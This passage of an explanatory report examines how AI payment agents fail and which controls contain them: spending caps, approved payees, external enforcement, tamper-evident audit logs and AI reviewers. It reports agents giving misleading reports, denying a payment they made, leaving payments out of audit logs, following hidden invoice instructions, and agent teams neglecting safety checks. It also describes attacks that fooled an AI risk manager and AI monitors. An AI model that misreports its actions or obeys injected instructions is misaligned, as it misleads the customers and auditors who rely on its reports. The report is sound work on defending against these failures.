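| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 42.7% |

All of Qwen3 235B's reports were in the correct format, so a program that checked only for a correctly formatted report would have accepted them. A program can find the mismatches by comparing each report with the ledger. DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-6 Sol had perfect scores, which suggests that this problem is avoidable.

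Checks for evidence problems are harder to automate. These problems include misquoting a source and ignoring an important fact, as when an agent buys a company's shares because its revenue grew but overlooks large losses in the same document. Two people with finance backgrounds had to read the reports and sources, and two outside practitioners helped settle their disagreements. The reviewers confirmed most of the problems, but the percentages also include some cases they couldn't verify.

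It is less clear whether the flagged trades lost money. Removing the trades with evidence problems would have raised returns by 8.9 percentage points on average across the 12 models that traded. But removing the same number of trades at random would have raised them by about 5.3 points, and chance could explain the difference. Many of the models may simply have traded too much. Each model also had only one run, with ten shares over four months.

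Misleading reports were common in the customer-service tests too. Banerjee and colleagues had a language model judge the agents' replies without seeing their actions. About one in nine replies that the model accepted came from runs that had failed another requirement, most often because the agent had skipped a required action or hadn't repeated it enough times. In one such run, GPT-5.5 took payments of $40 and $60 as the customer had asked and sent both receipts, but it recorded neither payment in the audit log, so an auditor relying on that log would have missed $100 of payments.

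### Agents that banks don't recognise

Fraud programs are trained on human customers' behaviour, so they can flag an agent's normal behaviour as fraud, as in the earlier example of a 3 a.m. purchase from a cloud server. Two industry leaders told a conference in June 2026 that banks' fraud and identity controls were not designed for software acting as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*).

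In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that several large US banks were finding AI agents in customers' accounts without the banks' permission. Usually the customer had given the agent a username and password, which most banks' rules forbid. In other cases, agents had contacted call centres or seemed to act without the customer's instructions. The article relies on unnamed sources, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank hadn't seen any rogue agents on its platforms.

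Morgan Stanley has begun blocking outside agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them. PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026) describes banks as "deleting" agents, but the original report mentions only blocks and restrictions. Most banks let agents view accounts without moving money, or are working towards it.

One executive told Mills that the bank struggles to tell whether a customer has authorised an agent. A bank in that position has to treat good and bad agents alike. Suppose 2% of agents' payments are bad and a false refusal costs $5. By the earlier formula, the bank should allow a $20 payment but refuse a $1,000 one it couldn't recover. It would then refuse all such $1,000 payments, even though 98% of them would be legitimate. A false refusal could cost far more than $5 if the customer depends on the agent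 to pay bills.

Six banks issued a joint warning about shopping agents in September (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks*). The Chinese financial news site 金融界 names five of them as NatWest, Bank of America, ING, ASB and Capital One, in *美银等多家银行警告：“AI 代购”或增加诈骗、欺诈和数据隐私泄露风险* (2026). The banks warned that an agent might ask for a customer's card details and type them into shopping sites, or steer the customer towards a payment method with weaker protection. They also said customers don't know whether an agent is acting in their interest, or whom to ask for help if it buys the wrong thing.

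The same banks argued that customers and shops should be free to choose among AI shopping services, and that different systems should work together. Their position is reasonable because a bank that admits only its own agent could make it favour the bank's own products, and US banks already let customers connect outside budgeting apps such as Quicken to their accounts. Demand for agents also seems to be growing. The British retailer John Lewis said that AI agents' share of searches had risen from 0.3% to 2.5% in a year.

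Blocking agents that identify themselves may also backfire, because some customers will probably keep sharing their passwords with agents that pass for human. Banks would then know even less about who is making a payment.

But the bank sometimes has to refund the losses when a customer chooses a careless agent, so it has a legitimate interest in which agents can move money. Several executives told Mills that customers will want to use agents but that being too permissive is too risky for now, so they would need to find a middle ground.

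### Approving without reading

ChatGPT Wallet asks the user to approve every payment, which should catch some purchases that are valid but wrong. No one seems to have published data on how often people approve an agent's payments without properly reading the request.

People have approved payments and trades without reading carefully. A Citigroup trader overrode 646 warnings without reading them all, and a second official at the bank missed an $81 trillion entry. But these incidents became known because something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Reading carefully doesn't always help, for example when a scammer calls pretending to be from a bank's fraud department.

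Suppose someone reads one payment request in five, approves the rest without reading them, and spots every mistake in the requests they read. They will stop 20% of the wrong payments. The records will show that they approved the other 80%, which may make those payments harder to dispute.

Careful readers also disagree about whether an agent's reply is acceptable. Banerjee and colleagues had two people rate each of 108 agent replies, and the pairs disagreed on 12. The raters saw the customer's instructions and the agent's messages but not its actions, which is roughly what someone approving a payment in a chat window might see. The researchers deliberately included many failures, so raters might agree more often on ordinary replies.

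An approval is also unreliable when the customer has the wrong information. In the run with three $55 payments, the customer approved the second one because the agent had denied making the first. That customer was a language model, so the run isn't evidence of how people behave, but a person who believed the agent could reasonably have done the same. If the approval screen had listed recent payments from the bank's records, the customer would have seen that the first one had gone through.

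### Small payments that add up

A $100 limit per payment would have allowed all three $55 payments, for a total of $165. A total budget of $100 would have stopped the second payment. So would a rule blocking any second payment within an hour, but that rule would also have blocked the customer who wanted to pay $40 by card and $60 through PayPal.

Agents can also get stuck repeating an action. In an earlier test by Banerjee and colleagues, a simulated customer wanted to know the status of an order. Grok 4.6 asked for a PIN it didn't need, and the customer invented one. Grok tried the PIN 18 times and was still trying when the test reached its ten-minute limit, although it had already looked up the order's status.

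Those attempts cost nothing, but an agent that paid $2 for each request to a data service, at one request every 30 seconds, would spend $1,920 overnight, in eight hours. No single payment would look unusual. Without a limit on total spending, the loss would keep growing until someone noticed, as it did with Knight's faulty router.

Some agents have overspent in simulations. Bansal and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, sometimes made excessive purchases with no clear basis. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which agents negotiating with each other overspent and agreed to unreasonable deals. Both results are weak evidence about how the best models of late 2026 behave.

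A limit on total spending works only if it covers every way the agent can pay. If an agent has a card, a bank account and a stablecoin wallet, each with its own $500 limit, the owner's exposure is $1,500. The card issuer can't see what the agent has spent from the wallet.

### One fault in many agents

Millions of people could use agents based on the same model, and those agents may make the same mistakes, whereas human shoppers usually make different ones.

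The table gives a rough comparison based on results from Banerjee and colleagues. The middle column shows the share of one agent's failed tasks that the other also failed. The last column shows the share we would expect if their failures were unrelated.

| | Failures in common | If failures were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, two runs of the same tasks | 80% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from OpenAI | 63% | 19% |
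| Claude Sonnet 5 and either of those GPT models | 48% | 19% |

Some of this overlap exists because certain tasks are hard for every model and because all the agents used the same surrounding software. The three comparisons also involve different models, so the gaps between them only suggest that related models fail in similar ways. A company that uses a second agent to check the first would probably do better with one from a different developer, but the two might still make many of the same mistakes. For example, every model that Bansal and colleagues tested tended to accept the first offer, regardless of who developed it.

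Shared faults change the timing of losses more than the average loss. Suppose 100,000 customers each have an agent that makes one payment a day, with a 0.1% chance of paying $50 for the wrong thing. If the mistakes are independent, about 100 agents pay for the wrong thing each day, losing about $5,000 in total. If all the agents share a fault that has a 0.1% chance of appearing on any given day, it takes almost three years on average to appear, and on that day all 100,000 agents pay for the wrong thing, losing $5 million.

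The average loss per day is the same in both cases, but refund departments and fraud teams could handle 100 complaints a day much more easily than 100,000 at once. A $50 limit on each agent wouldn't prevent the surge, because every agent would stay within it. A bank or card network could notice the fault by comparing payments across customers, but only if enough of the agents used that bank or network and their mistakes looked alike.

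## Which mix of controls suits fast AI agents?

An agent that pays without asking should have a hard limit on its total spending, enforced by ordinary software that the agent can't change. Lists of approved payees and human approval for large purchases can prevent many of the losses the limit allows. Someone also has to audit payments afterwards, because some purchases pass every check and are still wrong.

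### One wrong payment a second

Suppose a fault makes an agent send a wrong $5 payment every second. If its owner reviews the payments once a day, the agent can lose $432,000 in 86,400 payments between reviews. If an alarm prompts someone to stop the agent after 60 seconds, the loss is $300. But alarms can fail, and people can ignore them, as they did at Knight Capital. A hard cap of $500 a day stops the agent after 100 seconds even if nobody responds to the alarm.

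A badly designed cap allows larger losses. If it resets at midnight, an agent that goes wrong at 11:58 p.m. can spend $1,000 in under four minutes. A cap on spending over any 24-hour period avoids this. If the agent can start again each day without anyone checking it, the loss reaches $15,000 after 30 days. Hitting the cap should therefore suspend the agent until a person finds the cause.

A slow fault could trigger neither the alarm nor the cap. One wrong $5 payment an hour is only $120 a day, but it adds up to $43,800 a year.

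Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents with the same fault, and together they lose $5,000 a second. Their individual caps allow a total loss of $500,000, and even the 60-second alarm allows $300,000, so the company also needs a shared limit. If the agents normally spend a total of $10,000 a day, it might set the limit at $20,000, which the fault would reach within four seconds. Individual caps are still useful because they stop one faulty agent from using up the whole shared budget.

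The program that enforces the shared limit has to reserve money for each payment before the payment goes out, much as a card issuer reserves part of a customer's credit. If it only added up completed payments every ten seconds, the agents could spend $50,000 between counts. A drawback of the limit is that reaching it stops all 1,000 agents, including any that are working properly.

A shared limit is harder to arrange for 1,000 customers who use the same agent but different banks. No bank sees the total, so the company that provides the agent would need a way to pause the agent for all of them.

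### Comparing the controls

| Control | What it stops | What it costs | Who must run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on total spending | Further losses of any kind once spending reaches the cap | Blocks good payments on busy days | The bank, card issuer or wallet, or one service that covers all the agent's accounts |
| Cap on rate | Rapid losses, which gives people time to notice | Delays legitimate bursts of payments | The same organisations |
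| Approved payees | Payments to strangers, including many invoice frauds | Someone has to vet each new supplier | The owner keeps the list, and payment software enforces it |
| Delayed or reversible settlement | Losses from mistakes that someone notices in time | Suppliers wait for their money or risk losing it | The bank or payment system |
| Human approval above a threshold | Large purchases that are valid but wrong, if the approver reads the request | Staff time and delay | The owner |
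| Stop command | Every payment after someone uses it | Interrupts good work too | The owner, with the cooperation of every bank and wallet |
| Later audit | Repeats of a mistake, but not the first payment | Staff time, and the money may be gone | Someone who doesn't run the agent |

A rate cap works best with a total cap. At ten payments an hour, the faulty agent would need ten hours to reach its $500 limit, and a person could well notice the fault in that time.

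A list of approved payees should contain account numbers as well as names, because a fraudster can easily put a real supplier's name on an invoice. The agent must not be able to edit the list. The list won't stop the agent from paying a real supplier twice.

A delay helps only if someone uses the time to check. Holding the first payment to a new supplier for a day, while an employee calls the supplier, would inconvenience few people. The same delay would be useless for an agent that buys weather forecasts at one cent each.

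Human approval is worth its cost only for fairly large payments. Suppose reading a request takes $1 of someone's time, one payment in 500 is wrong, and the money can't be recovered. If the approver catches half the mistakes, approval is worthwhile for payments above $1,000. If the approver has grown used to clicking "yes" and catches only a fifth, the threshold rises to $2,500. Sending approvers fewer requests may therefore make each approval more useful.

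A stop command has to reach every account the agent can use. Without a spending cap, ten minutes spent finding out who can cancel the agent's card would cost $3,000. Companies should probably practise using the command so that they find any forgotten accounts, such as a stablecoin wallet, before an emergency.

### Keeping the rules outside the model

These controls are much more reliable if a separate program enforces them than if the owner tells the agent to follow them. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, describes a test by Gong, Samawi and Medda. An agent with direct access to trading accepted all 36 attempts to make it act without authorisation. With the rules written into its instructions, it still accepted 20. In a third design, the agent could only propose a trade, and an ordinary program checked its authority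 before issuing a one-time permit. That design accepted none of the attempts.

It also allowed all eight legitimate requests, but with a sample that small, the true rate of false refusals could still be as high as about 30%.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives somewhat better evidence on false refusals. It reports tests of Aegis, a program that checks each action before an agent carries it out and can allow it, block it or send it to a person. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. The delay that made pre-audit so unpopular has therefore almost disappeared for actions that need no human review. But if attacks are rare, most of the actions Aegis flags will be harmless.

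A separate program should also do the arithmetic. *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* (Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz, 2026) tested two models on placing small investment orders in 24 deliberately awkward situations. In one example, the fee is $2.50 for each $1,000 or part of it, so splitting a $900 order in two doubles the fee.

GPT-5.5 produced valid orders in 60% of runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 53%. Explaining the rules in words barely changed these rates. When a program worked out the fee arithmetic first, they rose to 100% and 99%. Most of Opus 4.8's failures were orders without amounts, which would cause a delay but wouldn't lose money. Both models are older than the best ones of late 2026, but a program can subtract today's payments from $500 without error, so there is no reason to ask a language model to do it.

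### What records does an auditor need?

Suppose an auditor finds that an agent bought 100 office chairs, within its mandate, when the office wanted 10. The auditor then needs to find out whose mistake it was. The owner may have left out the number, the agent may have ignored it, or hidden text on a seller's website may have changed it. The answer affects who should pay for the extra chairs and whether the company should fix its mandate, its agent or its list of sellers.

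Nian and colleagues say an auditor must be able to establish what happened, in what context, whether it followed the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. Ordinary logs often fail to establish at least one of these. A log may show that an agent made a payment but leave out the payee, or show an approved payment but not that a check had refused an earlier version. If managers must approve payments above $1,000 and the log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't tell from the log whether the agent complied.

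Trustworthy evidence requires a record that the agent doesn't write. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented firm whose agent sends emails. The agent's log has a valid digital signature and lists three emails, but the mail server shows four. The signature proves who supplied the entries, not that the list is complete. Zhao also cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in an agent's records. A tamper-evident log kept by the agent's own software revealed none of them, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

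Payments are easier to audit than many other agent actions because the bank keeps its own record of them. But as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) points out, a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. An auditor therefore has to compare the bank's record with a mandate that the agent can't alter.

The approval also has to name the payee and the amount. In Zhao's example, a user clicks "confirm" in a chat window, but the firm's authorisation system holds no approval for the email. The click shows only that someone using the account confirmed something. Zhao suggests that people approve a list of specific actions at once, because they may stop paying attention if asked about each one separately.

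A company's claim about its agent is easier to disprove than to confirm. Suppose the company claims that a manager approves every payment above $1,000. If the approval records are complete, one $2,000 payment without an approval disproves the claim. To confirm it, the auditor needs a full list of payments from an independent source and an approval for each one above $1,000. If some records are missing, the auditor should report that the claim can't be decided.

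Ren and colleagues looked for studies that recorded the five things needed to reconstruct a trading agent's decision: the information the agent used and when it arrived, the agent's stated reasons, the link between its intention and the order, the exact model and settings, and any human involvement. No study recorded all five, and the closest recorded three.

These records also help a company find the other effects of a fault. In the survey's invented example, a false headline on Monday leads an agent to believe that a firm's prospects have improved, and the agent buys the firm's shares twice that week. An auditor who finds the headline needs to know which purchases relied on that belief. Rerunning the agent may not show this, because the most advanced models in one test repeated their decisions on identical inputs only 50% to 96% of the time.

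The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to keep automatic logs, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Companies must keep the logs for at least six months, half as long as the typical fraud in ACFE's survey lasted. The rule may not apply to many payment agents. Algorithmic trading, for example, isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

### Can one AI check another?

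People can't check every payment that thousands of agents make, so companies will want AI reviewers. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) show why adding more agents may not add more checking. They asked either one agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

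With the model Mythos Preview, the team caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and between 1 and 5 points for the remaining two. In a second task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, so a company can't easily predict a team's behavior from a single agent's.

In the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the danger or try to fix it. These differences accounted for 84% of the gap, though this explanation fit the second task less well. Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and give all of them a written safety specification.

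The experiments used only Claude models and involved no payments, but a similar problem could easily occur in an accounts department. If one agent reads an invoice, another matches it to an order, and a third pays it, each may assume that another has checked the bank details. Separation of duties makes fraud harder, but it can leave nobody responsible for the whole payment.

A company could give one reviewer that responsibility and the power to block the payment. In the sepsis experiment, the agent in charge of safety was also one of the builders and could change any part of the program. A payment reviewer should probably not be able to change payments, because it wouldn't be independent if it could approve its own changes.

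Ren and colleagues propose stricter rules for an AI that audits other agents. It should have read-only access to the records and come from a different model family, since related models share many failures. Ordinary software should produce the evidence, every finding should cite specific records, and a person should make the final decision. Nobody has yet tested this design as a whole.

Other experiments in the survey suggest caution about relying on AI reviewers. In one, AI monitors looking for misconduct relied partly on names that revealed each agent's role. They did worse without the names, and a simpler detection program outperformed them. In another, attackers tricked the AI risk manager of a simulated trading team into reversing its decision on more than 95% of the days when an attack was possible. A spending cap should therefore keep working even if the AI reviewer approves everything.

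### Who pays when an agent gets it wrong?

US law doesn't hold an AI agent legally responsible, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). A person or a company has to bear the loss, and several large US banks want that to be the customer.

Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) announced terms, effective 24 November, that include a clause on third-party AI tools. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, explains that customers are now responsible for what their agents do in their accounts, including mistakes. Other large banks have also tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants. Customers might therefore be better protected when using their bank's assistant than a competitor's, which would give the bank a commercial reason to keep the rule.

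California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to lawsuits. Bramwell (2026) calls the legal protections "murky" in the consumer guide *Can You Get Your Money Back*.

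The meaning of "authorised" is part of the difficulty. The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits consumers' losses from unauthorised transfers, and a bank can't remove that protection by contract. But a transfer generally counts as authorised if the customer gave another person the means to access the account and hasn't told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. Congress wrote this exception long before customers could give their passwords to AI agents, and it isn't clear how the exception applies to such agents.

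British law has a similar gap. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* gives the hypothetical example of a very small business whose agent pays invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden instructions to use different bank details, and the agent follows them.

The business could ask for a refund on the grounds that the payment was unauthorised, but its bank may reply that the owner authorised the agent to pay invoices. The business could instead claim under the rules on authorised payment scams, which cover very small businesses. Those rules apply when a fraudster deceives "a consumer", but they don't specify whether deceiving the consumer's software counts.

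Owners can authorise an agent to pay only existing suppliers at verified account numbers. RUSI distinguishes this from giving the agent wider discretion to choose recipients. If an agent restricted in this way pays a different account, the owner has a stronger argument that the payment was never authorised.

### How much freedom should an agent have?

Supporters of strict limits can point to how fast agents spend and how hard it can be to recover the money. Gong, Samawi and Medda's design reflects this view by letting an AI propose a trade but never authorise one. Some banks go further and are rewriting their terms to ban personal agents, as Barmann (2026) reports in *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts*. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, distinguishes permission to spend from permission to judge. An owner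 who has given an agent $500 may not have meant to let it decide what the money is for.

Strict limits are the best protection against a fast fault, and they work even if an attacker controls the agent. But they can also make an agent fairly useless. For example, an assistant that may buy only one named product from one named shop saves its owner little more than the effort of checking out.

The opposite approach is to let agents spend freely and make someone pay for any harm they cause. Its best support comes from studies of people. After their experiment in Pakistan, Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat recommended giving purchasing officials more freedom and auditing them rigorously afterwards. Shavell's theory also favours liability when the person responsible knows more about the risk than a regulator and can afford to pay. The company that built an agent may well meet both conditions.

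Insurance could spread the remaining losses. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 $50 payments a month, and one is wrong and unrecoverable. Insurance at $75 a month would cover the $50 loss and leave $25 for the insurer. A person approving every payment, at 20 seconds each, would spend more than five and a half hours a month. The insurer would have a reason to charge less for agents with sensible controls.

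Insurance works best if agents make mistakes independently. Ren and colleagues cite research showing that relying on one underlying model creates a risk that nobody can diversify away. An insurer with 100,000 customers using the same agent could receive all their claims on the same day. Liability also gives little protection if the agent's provider has less money than its agents can lose.

A third approach gives an agent more freedom as it builds up a good record. OpenAI expects people to delegate more over time, and Pablo Fourez of Mastercard expects confidence to grow through use. Both companies would profit from this, but the argument is sound, because employers already treat staff in a similar way. They don't let a new employee sign large contracts, and they don't check every small purchase once the employee has experience.

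An agent needs a long record of correct payments before it can safely make large ones without human approval. Suppose human approval costs $1 per payment and catches every mistake, and lost money can't be recovered. The table shows how many payments in a row an agent must get right before its owner can be 95% confident that approval costs more than it saves.

| Payment size | Approval stops being worthwhile if fewer payments are wrong than | Correct payments needed | Time at ten payments a day |
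|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 1 in 20 | About 60 | 6 days |
| $100 | 1 in 100 | About 300 | 1 month |
| $1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 10 months |

An auditor has to examine the payments to know that they were correct. If the audit finds only half the mistakes, the agent needs a record twice as long. Small purchases are also weak evidence about large ones, because a dishonest seller has much more reason to deceive an agent that can spend $1,000.

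The record may also stop applying when the model changes. Ren and colleagues note that companies sometimes update the models behind agents without telling the customer. They suggest basing an agent's risk rating on what it does, such as which tools it uses, how large its orders are and how often people overrule it. A change in the rating could trigger a new review. None of the studies they surveyed rates an agent this way. Until someone does, an owner who learns of an update can lower the agent's limits and raise them again if it performs well.
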